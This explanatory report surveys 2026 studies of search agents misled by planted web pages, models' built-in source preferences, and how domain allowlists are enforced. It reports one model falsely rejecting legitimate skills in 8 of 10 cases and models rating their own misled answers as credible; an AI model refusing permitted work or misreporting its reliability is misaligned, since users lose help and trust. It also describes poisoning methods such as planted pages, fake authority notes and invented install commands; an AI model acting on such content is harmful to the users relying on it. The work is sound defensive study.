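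When a prompt told the models to find independent sources, endorsements fell from 17.4 to 6.1 per cent of manipulated cases for MiniMax M2.7, from 20.1 to 12.9 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 31.4 to 24.6 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. On Gemini 3 Flash, the prompt stopped the hidden false evidence completely but did not help against the citation chain, where the rate went from 65.9 to 68.2 per cent. Such an instruction is of limited use if the model cannot tell which sources are independent.

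The software around a model can also make it easier to mislead. When Chen and colleagues ran the same three models inside OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, in close to its default configuration, two endorsed fewer products. Gemini 3 Flash endorsed slightly more overall, and its endorsement rate for the single apparent authority rose from 27.3 to 59.1 per cent. They did not find out which part of OpenClaw caused this. A buyer who wants to know how easily an agent is misled would have to test the whole product.

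Asking a model to check its own work doesn't solve this problem. For the technology questions, the researchers had each model rate the credibility of its own answers and compared these ratings with those of a separate model that wasn't told about the attack. The two ratings were close (0.80 and 0.75) when the agent had resisted the planted pages. When the pages had misled the agent, it rated its answer at 0.61, while the separate model rated it at 0.30.

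### Rejecting something real

The planted products in SearchGEO were all invented, so a model could score a perfect 0.0 per cent by dismissing every unfamiliar name. The researchers' records suggest that Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a better method, flagging planted results as possibly coordinated and answering from the others. GPT-5.4 mini got nearly the same score with an average of only 1.36 searches per case, apparently by relying on what it had learned in training. Searching more did not guarantee safety, since DeepSeek V4 Pro searched 4.9 times per case and still endorsed 9.1 per cent of the products.

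The two best models behaved differently in a smaller experiment on "skills", add-on packages that equip agents for new tasks. A bad recommendation here ends in an install command. Chen and colleagues asked ten high-stakes questions about skills for OpenClaw, which exists. With clean search results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 denied that OpenClaw or its skills were legitimate in 8 of 10 cases and gave no useful answers, while GPT-5.4 mini answered all ten sensibly. The researchers then added three false pages that all named the same invented skill. Claude refused every time, while GPT-5.4 mini recommended the invented skill every time and gave the command to install it.

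The 8 in 10 is a measured rate of false rejection, which attack success rates don't capture. The finding is narrow, because Claude rejected nothing legitimate in three clean questions about another agent system, Hermes Agent, or in eight about ordinary developer tools. When the researchers rewrote four of the OpenClaw scenarios so that the skill would only read information, the false rejections disappeared, though three of the four answers were still unhelpful. Claude seems to have reacted to the stakes as well as to the OpenClaw name. Chen and colleagues did not separate the effect of brand recognition from that of thin search results.

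The GPT models failed more broadly. Across OpenClaw, Hermes Agent and Anthropic's own skills, GPT-5.4 mini accepted the invented skill in 17 of 18 cases, and the larger GPT-5.5 did so in 16. So a model can do almost perfectly on VPNs and diabetes supplements yet accept nearly anything in a field that is new to it.

### One false article in an invented web

In *The Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) prevented the model from relying on background knowledge. They generated four miniature internets, each with about 20 websites, and thousands of articles about laws, companies and events that do not exist. About 43 per cent of the sites were unreliable by design. They then wrote questions with exact answers and threw out any that a strong model could answer without searching.

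That left 587 questions. Six OpenAI models attempted each one ten times with ordinary search results and ten times with a false article at the top of the results for the first search. The rest of the index stayed the same, including the articles with the right answer. Agents could search and read for up to 100 rounds. Their prompt included a warning that some articles might be fabricated and advice to compare sources.

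| Model | Accuracy, ordinary results | Accuracy, one false article on top | Tool calls per question, ordinary | Tool calls per question, false article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 6.45 | 6.61 |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 3.88 | 4.23 |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 1.83 | 1.86 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 1.14 | 1.13 |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

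The two smallest models almost never used the search tool, so their results don't show how misleading pages affect them. The accuracy of the other four fell by 23 to 47 percentage points. These four searched barely more than usual, even though the false article contradicted everything else they could have found. GPT-4o typically made a single search and answered from the list of results.

In one of Shah and Ozgur's examples, models must find the maximum penalty under an invented law on AI agents in financial markets. At least four articles give the right figure, $2.5 million. A false article gives $8.7 million, cites a study that doesn't exist, and attributes the $2.5 million figure to an abandoned draft. GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90 per cent confidence. The models' stated confidence generally stayed high even as their accuracy collapsed.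 GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false figure because it weighed the evidence wrongly.

People did far better than the agents. On 50 of the questions, human volunteers with the same search tool were right 98 per cent of the time with ordinary results and 93 per cent with the false article. Shah and Ozgur use this only to show that the questions were answerable, which is sensible with so small a sample. The volunteers were also told that the whole world was synthetic, which the agents' prompt did not mention.

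Shah and Ozgur suspect that models treat the top position as a mark of quality, but they did not test the false article in lower positions. In SearchGEO, position made no clear difference for Gemini 3 Flash, which is some evidence against their explanation, though that result concerns a different model and a different kind of question. The article's content may also have mattered, since a page that calls the true figure a common mistake gives the agent a reason to dismiss every accurate source it reads afterwards.

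### Why the two tests disagree

No model took both tests, and Shah and Ozgur used older models, so part of the difference may be progress. But the tests are also scored differently. An agent passes a SearchGEO case if it doesn't recommend one particular invented brand, so it can name a famous competitor, refuse to answer or never mention the brand. An agent that believed nothing it read would therefore get a perfect score. It would get zero on the Synthetic Web, where an agent has to produce the exact answer and refusing counts as a failure.

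Background knowledge probably explains more. Models learned a lot about password managers and tenancy law in training, so they can weigh a page about an unfamiliar product against what they already know. In the Synthetic Web they had no prior knowledge to weigh against whatever they read first. GPT-5.4 mini's results in SearchGEO fit this explanation well, because it was nearly immune to misleading pages on familiar subjects but nearly helpless on invented skills. If the explanation is right, the county's agent is fairly safe when someone asks whether boiling water removes lead, but much less safe when someone asks about a filter that came out last month.

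### A reporter's invented web page

A test on the real web in 2026 fits the same explanation. Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, described it in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He published an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, based on a South Dakota contest that never took place, and put himself first. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim when people asked about it. According to Futurism, Anthropic's Claude was not fooled, and other chatbots occasionally noted that the page might be a joke until Germain revised it.

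The subject made this easy. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that almost nobody had ever searched for it, so Germain's page had hardly any rivals. That limits what the test can show about questions that many good sources cover, but it does apply to commerce, where new brands and narrow product categories also have few independent pages. Germain mentions a study in which about 44 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to requests for the best product of some kind cited a company's own article ranking itself first. He also found that chatbots used a company's fake study when they summarised reviews of a medical product.

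Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then published a rival article naming herself champion, but the chatbot she tried to fool still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because several pages now mentioned his title, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false. If so, exposing the hoax helped keep it going, and the chatbot was counting mentions that all traced back to him as if they were independent.

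The software company Ahrefs ran a larger test with an imaginary maker of luxury paperweights. PPC Land's *What Ahrefs fake brand experiment actually proved about AI search* reports that Ahrefs spread conflicting stories about the firm and put 56 questions to eight AI platforms. Almost all the platforms used the made-up stories, even though the firm's official website denied them. Ahrefs concluded that AI chooses lies over truth, but Roger Montti of Search Engine Journal disputed this. One problem with Ahrefs's conclusion is that the firm did not exist, so its official denials were no truer than the rumours. Germain's hoax avoids this problem because its claims were actually false.

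Google has since amended its spam policies to explicitly mention attempts to manipulate AI answers. It told reporters that the change only clarified rules it already enforced, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

States have strong motives to plant misleading pages. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false stories, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33 per cent of their answers to questions about them. NewsGuard concluded that the network publishes falsehoods to get them into chatbots' answers, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). The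 American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, had reached a similar view a month earlier. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) quotes its warning about "LLM grooming", the name now used for this tactic.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues doubted this and tested it in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, running each chatbot four times in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site. Only four cited a Pravda site to support a false claim. The other answers that cited one mostly cautioned that the claim was unverified or linked it to known disinformation, although about a third presented the network as one source among "conflicting reports".

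Their main argument is that successful grooming should show up on all sorts of questions, but the citations came from only some of the 13. Three questions were about famous falsehoods that reputable outlets had debunked, and these produced none of the 34 citations. Five came from NewsGuard's report and produced 14. The other five closely followed obscure Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia, and produced 20. They blame this pattern on data voids, which are topics that reliable sources have covered little or not at all, so a search returns whatever exists.

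Alyukov and colleagues also object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions, chose obscure ones likely to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and counted some answers as repetition when the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation. These are good reasons not to treat 33 per cent as the rate an ordinary user would encounter. Their own figure of 5 per cent has similar weaknesses, since it comes from 13 questions asked on a single day in April 2025. The rate also varied considerably between chatbots, with Gemini supporting the false claim in 13.5 per cent of its answers.

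"Grooming" describes what the network's owners intend and "data void" describes why a page reaches the chatbot, so both explanations can be true, as an article in Lawfare argues. Deliberate seeding would be most likely to work in a void. Alyukov and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out such seeding, but reply that the Pravda sites translate everything in bulk, whether or not Western media cover it, which is not how one would exploit gaps. However, a network that publishes on everything will fill the gaps even if its owners don't know where they are.

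DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network in Wikipedia's references and in Community Notes, the user-written corrections on X. An agent can therefore pick up a Pravda claim from a page that its approver considers sound, even if the network's 150 domains are blocked.

Later tests have produced varying results. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that ten chatbots repeated false claims in the news 35 per cent of the time in August 2025, up from 18 per cent a year before. That audit covered false claims in the news generally, not just the Pravda network's. An informal retest that the University of Technology Sydney published that November (UTS (2025)) repeated some of NewsGuard's questions and found no citations of Pravda sites.

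The most careful of the recent tests is NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a partnership with NewsGuard. The two organisations wrote 30 questions about 15 recent falsehoods from Russia, China and Iran, and put them to six chatbots in July 2026. The chatbots debunked the falsehood about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunking only if it opened by correcting the claim, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. The remaining quarter therefore includes muddled answers as well as complete failures, and can't be compared with the 5 per cent.

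NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines. It counted a search as a failure if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. By that measure, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the falsehoods. Google replied that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers included useful context. That is partly fair, but the context can come late. Meta's chatbot described a fabricated magazine report as real and didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

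The language of the question may also matter. When ChatGPT was asked in English how many people had signed a Taiwanese petition against the president, it warned that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. When NewsGuard asked DeepSeek about such a petition in Mandarin, it cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik for the false claim that over a third of Taiwan's population had signed.

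Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, according to NPR. This supports the data-void explanation, though the network's owners may still have acted deliberately. Blocking the Pravda sites would keep their claims out of many answers, but it would leave the agent with no evidence on questions that nobody else has covered. The agent would then have to report that it has no answer, or someone would have to publish a reliable page for it to find.

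## Which sources do language models favour by default?

An agent with open web access has no list of approved sources, but its language model still favours some sources over others. When two texts disagree, many models tend to favour one from a government office over one from a social media user. They also pick some shops more often than others when the products are equally suitable. Nobody approved these preferences, and an organisation that deploys an agent probably never sees them.

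Three studies from 2026 measured such preferences, in increasingly realistic settings. A "preference" here is only a regular pattern in a model's answers.

### Invented facts from invented sources

To test whether a source's name matters by itself, a researcher has to remove everything else that could make one claim more believable than another. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) did this in *Whose Facts Win?* by using invented facts and invented sources. They took 373 fictional people, buildings, companies and other entities, each described in a table of facts, and made copies that differed in a single fact, such as a date of birth, which produced 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. The sources were newspapers and government agencies in fictional places, private individuals, and social media users with names like @GrantedMortal7505.

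They tested 13 models that anyone can download, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Each model had to answer a question about the disputed fact by choosing A or B, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each answer. Their source preference metric is the change in that probability once the sources have names:

source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

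Suppose, with invented numbers, that two tables give different birth dates for Sarah Kim. With no sources named, the model gives the date in the first table a probability of 0.70, perhaps only because it comes first. When the researchers attribute that table to a civil registry and the other to a social media user, the probability rises by 0.10 to 0.80. With the tables in the opposite order, the probability of the registry's date rises by 0.20, from 0.30 to 0.50. The average change is 15 percentage points in the registry's favour. Subtracting the starting probability corrects for the model's tendency to favour one position. The result measures how much naming the sources changes the probability, not which date the model ends up favouring, and in the second order it is still undecided.

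All 13 models favoured a claim with any kind of source over one marked "No source available". Overall, the models ranked government sources first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual.

Every model also tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. To check that the models weren't just reacting to big numbers, Schuster and colleagues relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, and the preference disappeared. A person's age, gender or academic title had only weak effects.

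Asking a model which sources it trusts does not reliably reveal how it ranks them. Thirteen models were asked directly which of two sources was more credible, for 15 contrasts. In 139 of the 195 cases, the stated preference favoured the same source as the model's behaviour did, and more strongly, but in 38 it favoured the other source.

The models also had to choose between two equally plausible tables, where a careful reader might decline. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models still gave it a low probability. When no sources were named, Qwen2.5 32B gave it 59 per cent on average, while OLMo 2 7B gave it 0.2 per cent. The order of source types stayed the same for 11 of the 13 models after the option was added.

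### How repetition reverses the order

The preference for government sources turned out to be fragile. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against a conflicting claim from social media, and presented that claim in three ways:

- Two different users each supplied an identical table. All 13 models now favoured the users, and the average shift was 34 percentage points.
- The same two users appeared together in the heading of a single table. The models kept to the government's version, and the average shift was only 6 points.
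- One user's table appeared twice. All 13 models favoured the user, with an average shift of 30 points, although the second copy added no evidence.

The models responded strongly to a second copy of a user's post and weakly to a second user, which is nearly the opposite of what the evidence warrants. Suppose the registry is right 95 per cent of the time and each user 70 per cent, that they err independently, and that only two dates are possible. If one user contradicts the registry, the registry's date still has about an 89 per cent chance of being correct. A second independent user who agrees with the first should lower that to 78 per cent, however the page is laid out, while a second copy of the first user's post should leave it at 89.

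This repetition bias may not affect every model. Chen and colleagues found that three copies of a page persuaded Gemini 3 Flash no more than one copy did. Gemini 3 Flash is newer than the models Schuster and colleagues tested, and it could search and write a full answer, whereas those models had to pick a letter without step-by-step reasoning. Either difference could explain the result.

The researchers told the models to assess the credibility of the sources behind each answer and to ignore simple repetition. This weakened the bias, but usually not enough to restore the original order.

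Training worked better. The researchers made a copy of Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, and trained the copy (the student) to give the same answers as the unchanged original (the teacher). The training minimised

0.2 × D(teacher without repeats, student without repeats) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repeats, student with repeats)

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they separate. The larger term penalises the student if a repeated table changes its answer. The smaller term discourages it from forgetting the teacher's preferences. Training used only newspapers and private individuals, and testing used government and social media sources, so the student could not succeed by memorising particular types.

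The training, combined with a prompt to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2 per cent, from 45.9 to 9.55 points when a claim with no source competed with a government one. The student model kept at least 72.5 per cent of the original preferences. The preference for government fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points in that comparison, but rose from 3.4 to 9.1 against social media, so the method changed the ranking somewhat as well as protecting it from repetition. The method also cannot correct the teacher, so if the original model trusts the wrong kind of source, the student learns to trust it more steadily.

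The researchers acknowledge that deleting duplicate tables would have solved the problem in this artificial setting. Copies are harder to recognise on the web because people reword them, and two similar pages may come from people who each checked the facts.

### When the name outweighs the article

A model can absorb the reputations of real outlets from its training text. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) studied how these reputations affect models' choices among news articles, research papers and online shops. It tested GPT-4.1 Mini and Nano and ten open-weight models of at most 15 billion parameters from the Llama, Phi, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek families.

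The basic method was to show a model two items with the same substance under different source names and ask which was better. In the news task, the model played an editor choosing which of two articles to publish. If it kept choosing the same outlet across many pairs and in both orders, the outlet's name was responsible for the choice. Larger models generally had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences had largely similar ones.

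The researchers then tested the models on real news from AllSides, a website that collects articles on the same event from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. For each of 3,855 events, a model had to choose the article that best met journalistic standards. Most of the larger models chose left-leaning and centrist outlets more often than right-leaning ones, and the imbalance grew when the models could see the outlets' names. When the researchers swapped the names, the choices largely followed the names, so an article from a right-leaning outlet did well under the name of a left-leaning or centrist one.

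This shows that the models failed at their task of judging the article, but not that all the outlets deserve equal trust. An auditor who looked only at the final choices might conclude that a model dislikes right-leaning arguments, when much of the effect comes from the label.

Telling models to ignore preconceived notions about news sources and consider only the quality of the article made little difference, and in some cases increased their preference for left-leaning and centrist material. Prompts did work in another task, where models chose among Amazon sellers offering the same product. When told to prioritise price, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest seller 70 per cent of the time, up from 48.4 per cent. When told to prioritise delivery, it chose the fastest 69.3 per cent of the time, up from 53.9 per cent. Khan and colleagues see no contradiction, because the first task requires a model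 to ignore a preference and the second gives it one to follow. The price is also printed on the page, whereas an outlet's reputation can still influence how a model judges "quality".

A language model's preference for a source can depend on how the source is named. GPT-4.1 Nano favoured Associated Press Fact Check in 80 per cent of comparisons under its full name, but in only 53 per cent under its X handle, @apfactcheck. A model that responds to how a name looks may undervalue a genuine account and overvalue an impostor whose name looks more familiar.

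The origin of these preferences is unclear. The researchers counted how often outlets' names appear in the same documents as the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text. The counts did not explain the rankings, since Fox News had a high count but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC had low counts but ranked high. Two models built on the same Llama base had markedly different preferences, so later training clearly plays some part. A developer can therefore change which sources an agent favours while training it for something else.

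### Preferences in working search agents

In both studies, the researchers chose what the model read. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, instead let agents run their own web searches for 4,822 requests for products, places to stay and academic papers. The agents saw up to ten results at a time, each with a title, an extract and a web address, but could not open the pages. They then selected the results worth showing to the user.

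The 12 models were GPT-5.4-nano, GPT-5.6-Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu 3 8B, Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3-30B and Qwen2.5-32B.

An agent might select a website often because its items are better or appear higher in the results. To rule out these explanations, the researchers used a separate model to label which of the user's requirements each item met, without giving it the item's source. They then compared only items that met the same requirements. They also rotated each list of results until every item had appeared in every position. They combined the comparisons with a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from head-to-head results. A score of +10 means the agent would select a website's items 10 percentage points more often than those of an average website.

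| Source | Type of request | GPT-5.6-Luna | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Range across 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart | Products | +24 | +11 | +11 to +25 |
| Amazon | Products | +16 | +6 | −6 to +27 |
| Target | Products | +8 | 0 | 0 to +12 |
| Booking.com | Places to stay | +15 | +6 | +6 to +21 |
| Expedia | Places to stay | −9 | −6 | −21 to −3 |
| Facebook | Places to stay | −42 | −43 | −52 to −19 |
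| arXiv | Academic papers | +28 | +29 | +16 to +34 |
| Medium | Academic papers | −23 | −26 | −26 to −5 |

Every model favoured some sources and avoided others for all three types of request, and these were mostly the same across models. Favouring arXiv, an archive of research papers, over the blogging site Medium is easy to defend when the user wants papers. The gap between Booking.com and Expedia is harder to justify because they offer much the same service.

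These preferences could also outweigh the user's request. Song and colleagues studied pairs of items in which one met every requirement the other did plus one more, and counted the cases where the agent selected only one of the two. When the worse item came from a favoured source and the better one from a disfavoured source, the agent chose the worse item 68 per cent of the time in the median case. When the sources were reversed, it did so 2 per cent of the time. When the agent had no clear preference about either source, the figure was 19 per cent, which is a rough estimate of how often agents make this mistake without the influence of source preferences.

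To confirm that the source's identity was partly responsible, the researchers swapped the web addresses of two equally suitable items without changing the text. For products, showing a favoured address instead of a disfavoured one raised an item's selection rate by 19 points (GPT-5.4-nano) to 65 points (Llama 4 Maverick). The effect was smaller for academic papers, at 9 to 21 points, and for places to stay it was not statistically significant in three models.

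Within the Qwen and Llama families, the newer models had stronger preferences, so progress may not remove them. These percentages may not apply to untested models, and none of the three studies covers GPT-6 Astra or any Anthropic model.

### What reduced the preference

Song and colleagues noticed that agents often relied on a source's reputation when information was missing. In one case, a user wanted a *Star Wars* shirt for under $50, and neither the Walmart listing nor the eBay listing gave a price. The agent chose Walmart's because of "typical Walmart pricing".

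They tested three remedies on five models, each time offering two products that met the same requirements, one from a favoured retailer and one from a disfavoured retailer. They either added the same suitable price to both listings, told the agent that the web address had nothing to do with the price, or told it that the disfavoured retailer was usually cheap.

| Model | Chose favoured retailer, no remedy | Same price shown | Told address is irrelevant to price | Told other retailer is cheap |
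|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

Telling an agent to disregard the source failed, as it had with the news articles. Supplying the missing fact helped all five models, though Qwen3.5-27B hardly changed. Praising the other retailer had a larger effect on three of them. However, this replaces one assumption with another that may be false, and someone has to know in advance which source the model disfavours.

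Changing the training data can also create or remove a preference. The researchers invented pairs of shop names and trained three small models to choose the product that met more of a user's requirements. When one shop's name appeared with the better product in 80 per cent of the training examples, the models later picked that shop 70 to 75 per cent of the time when the products were equally suitable. When it appeared with the better product in 20 per cent of the examples, they picked it 25 to 29 per cent of the time. Balanced examples produced no preference. They also removed an existing preference for Amazon, which the models had picked 54 to 63 per cent of the time before this training and about 50 per cent afterwards.

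The models in this experiment were rewarded for picking better products, not for preferring a particular shop, but the shop's name happened to be a clue to which products were better. The researchers warn that the process could reinforce itself if agents' selections become training data, because favoured sources would then appear even more often as the right choice.

### Knowledge or prejudice?

A source's past record is evidence, so a model with no preferences would be a poor judge. Some preferences in these studies seem to reflect knowledge. Khan and colleagues found that models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 per cent of the time for papers about health, but 19 per cent of the time for papers about computer vision. Song and colleagues found that, among the websites agents encountered most often, those whose items met more requirements on average tended to have higher preference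 scores. The correlation was 0.78 for products, 0.60 for places to stay and 0.68 for academic papers.

A model can choose one source far more often than another without being prejudiced. Suppose an agent has accuracy figures for two shops: 82 per cent of the first shop's listings are accurate, and 80 per cent of the second's. If two listings are otherwise identical, the agent should choose the first shop every time, even though the shops are almost equally reliable. The tests with equal items therefore show that a preference exists, but not whether it is too strong.

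The 68 per cent figure is more worrying, because in those cases the preference visibly worked against the user. But the judging model had only a title and an extract, and it counted only the user's stated requirements. Someone looking for a hotel may also want to book it, and might reasonably prefer a Booking.com page to a Facebook post that mentions one more amenity.

A preference reflects knowledge rather than prejudice if it gives way to better evidence. Guessing that Walmart is cheap is sensible when the price is missing, but the guess should stop mattering once both prices are shown. Qwen3.5-27B still chose the favoured retailer 94 per cent of the time when it had both prices. The choice may have reflected something else, such as delivery or returns, but a guess about price could no longer justify it.

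An unverified label deserves even less weight. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) gave models a note that endorsed a wrong answer and was attributed to a verified source. In seven of the eight models, the note overturned between 45 and 88 per cent of the answers that had been right without it, and notes that sounded more authoritative had more effect. It can be rational to defer to a source that somebody has verified, but anyone can type the words "verified source", including the marketer who wrote the Brand X review.

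The default order of source types has the same limitation, because it ranks categories of source without regard to their track records. Schuster and colleagues deliberately avoid recommending it, noting that interest groups can capture institutions and that individuals from marginalised groups are sometimes more credible than the official account. They also cite a 1951 study in which Americans found one individual, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. In the county's case, the default order would favour the government page over the residents' forum even on which filters are on sale, where the page is out of date.

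## What does an allowlist control, and what does it miss?

An organisation that doesn't want to rely on its model's own preferences can list the sources its agent may use. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all let customers do this by domain, the part of a web address that names the site, such as sec.gov. The list applies only at certain points in a search, and text can still reach the agent at other points without being checked against it.

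### One search, step by step

Suppose the county office runs its agent on AgentCore, Amazon's service for building and operating agents. The office's administrator allows three sites: the government site, the certification database and the residents' forum. A staff member asks whether the Brand X filter removes lead.

The agent first writes a query. The allowlist doesn't affect the wording, even though "Brand X lead certification" and "best filter for lead" will find different pages. The agent can add its own filters, which specify domains to include or exclude and a range of publication dates. According to AWS's *Domain and publish date filters for Web Search on AgentCore*, a gateway between the agent and its tools then combines these filters with the administrator's, runs the query against Amazon's index of the web, and checks the raw results against the filters before returning anything.

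If Amazon has not indexed the certification database, the county gains nothing by allowing it. Amazon therefore limits which sources an agent can use, even when the customer has chosen every domain itself.

The gateway discards any result without a recognisable domain and, if the agent has set a date range, any result without a recognised publication date. AWS describes this as putting precision before recall, which means that the agent may get fewer results but all of them will satisfy the filters. The county could lose useful sources as a result. For example, a certificate in a database may have no publication date, so a filter for pages from the past year could remove it and keep a forum post from last week.

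The agent gets back a ranked list of results, each with an extract, a web address, a title and a publication date, according to AWS's *Announcing Web Search on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore for Agentic Web Retrieval* (2026). The agent can answer from the extracts alone or use another tool to fetch a whole page.

The allowlist has no control over the final step, when the agent writes its answer. The model can still draw on everything it learned in training, so it can cite the approved database for a claim that came from its training data. AWS assures customers who restrict a medical research agent that every result it cites will verifiably come from an approved source. Even if the citation does, the claim it is attached to may not.

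### A list the agent can narrow but not widen

The filters that an agent sets for each search date from August 2026. According to AWS's *Web Search in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds domain and published date filtering* (2026), administrators gained an allowlist for the whole gateway at the same time. The two sets of filters combine by a simple rule. Let A be the domains the administrator allows and R the domains the agent asks for in one search. Let B be the domains the administrator blocks and S the domains the agent excludes. Then

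domains searched = (A ∩ R) − (B ∪ S)

The search covers only domains that are on both the administrator's list and the agent's, and it leaves out any domain that either has blocked. In AWS's example, the administrator allows a.com, b.com and c.com, the agent requests b.com, c.com and d.com, and the search covers b.com and c.com. If the agent doesn't specify any domains, the administrator's list applies unchanged.

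An agent's search request can narrow the administrator's allowlist or add to the blocklist, but it can't add domains to the allowlist or remove them from the blocklist. The agent therefore can't reach a site that the administrator has ruled out, even if a prompt injection has taken control of its search requests. This is the best argument for enforcing a list outside the model.

However, the gateway drops d.com silently. An agent that asks for an independent laboratory's site and gets nothing back may tell the user that no independent tests exist, when the gateway had blocked the site. A developer can reduce this risk by telling the agent which domains it may search.

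An allowlist also doesn't stop an agent from choosing badly among the approved sites. Suppose the administrator allows the Brand X website because staff need to look up cartridge sizes. When somebody asks about lead, the agent could search only that site, and the gateway would allow it.

### Who writes the restriction into the search

A list protects the organisation only if something other than the model enforces it. AWS describes a company that runs research agents for 200 customers in healthcare, law and finance, each with its own permitted sources. The sample code puts the customer's list in the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) and tells the model to attach the list to every search. AWS promises that the healthcare customer's agent will never cite Reddit, but then warns that this method "isn't hard enforcement" because it relies on the model to follow instructions.

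AWS recommends the administrator's list for hard enforcement, but that list holds at most 100 domains. If each of the 200 customers needed three domains of its own, the list would have to hold 600. A shared list would also let the finance customer's agent search the medical sites. Such a company would do better to have ordinary program code write the filters into each search request, since the model cannot bypass filters it doesn't write.

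A restriction set in one piece of software may also not carry over to another. LiteLLM, a program that passes requests between applications and AI services, has a general setting for filtering searches by domain. LiteLLM documentation that predates Amazon's August filters lists this setting as "ignored (no equivalent)" for searches through AgentCore. An organisation that filled in the setting without checking whether it worked would have wrongly believed its agent was restricted.

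Some users try to limit an agent's search to one domain by typing "site:" and the domain into the query, as they would on Google. Gumloop's *Why Don't Google Search Operators Work in My Agent's Web Search?* (2026) explains that none of the outside search providers behind the company's agent-building product interprets such operators, and it advises customers to use the provider's own filters instead. Anyone who reads the agent's query in a log would see what looks like a restriction, even though the operator had no such effect.

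Even a setting that works may follow a different rule from Amazon's. Google Cloud's *Google Search tool* lets a developer exclude up to 2,000 domains and list up to 20 "preferred" ones, and it restricts results to the preferred domains. Exclusions override everything else. The developer can also name up to 20 individual pages for the agent to read. These take precedence over the preferred domains, so the agent can apparently read a named page on a site outside that list. The agent's instructions can supply more pages while it works. This rule is looser than Amazon's, but it lets an approver admit one good page without admitting the rest of its site.

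### Extracts from sites that are not on the list

An organisation can run Claude Desktop, Anthropic's application for personal computers, on models hosted by a cloud company such as Google or Microsoft. For this setup, Anthropic's *Web search and web fetch* distinguishes search, which sends a query and returns ranked results, from fetch, which retrieves the page at a particular address. The administrator can list the hosts (in effect, the domains) that the agent may contact. This list applies to fetch but not to search, which usually runs on the cloud company's servers.

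The county's agent could therefore read the main claim of the page promoting Brand X in the search results, even if it couldn't open the page. Anthropic says that when an organisation connects its own search server, the application uses at most ten results and cuts each extract to 600 characters. "Brand X removes lead" takes 20. Agents do act on extracts, as GPT-4o did in the test with an invented web.

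The same list has different effects in different parts of the application. Claude Desktop has a mode for conversation (Chat), one for longer office tasks (Cowork) and one for programming (Code). Anthropic's current documentation gives these rules for a list that names some hosts:

| What the agent does | Effect of the list of permitted hosts |
|---|---|
| Searches the web | None |
| Fetches a page in Chat or Cowork | Blocks every unlisted host, including one reached through a redirect |
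| Fetches a page in Code | Gives listed hosts advance permission, but does not block others |
| Runs a command in Cowork's sandbox | Blocks unlisted hosts, except those that a plugin declares for its own tool |
| Runs a command in Code's sandbox | Blocks unlisted hosts |
| Runs a command in Code on Windows, where there is no sandbox | None |

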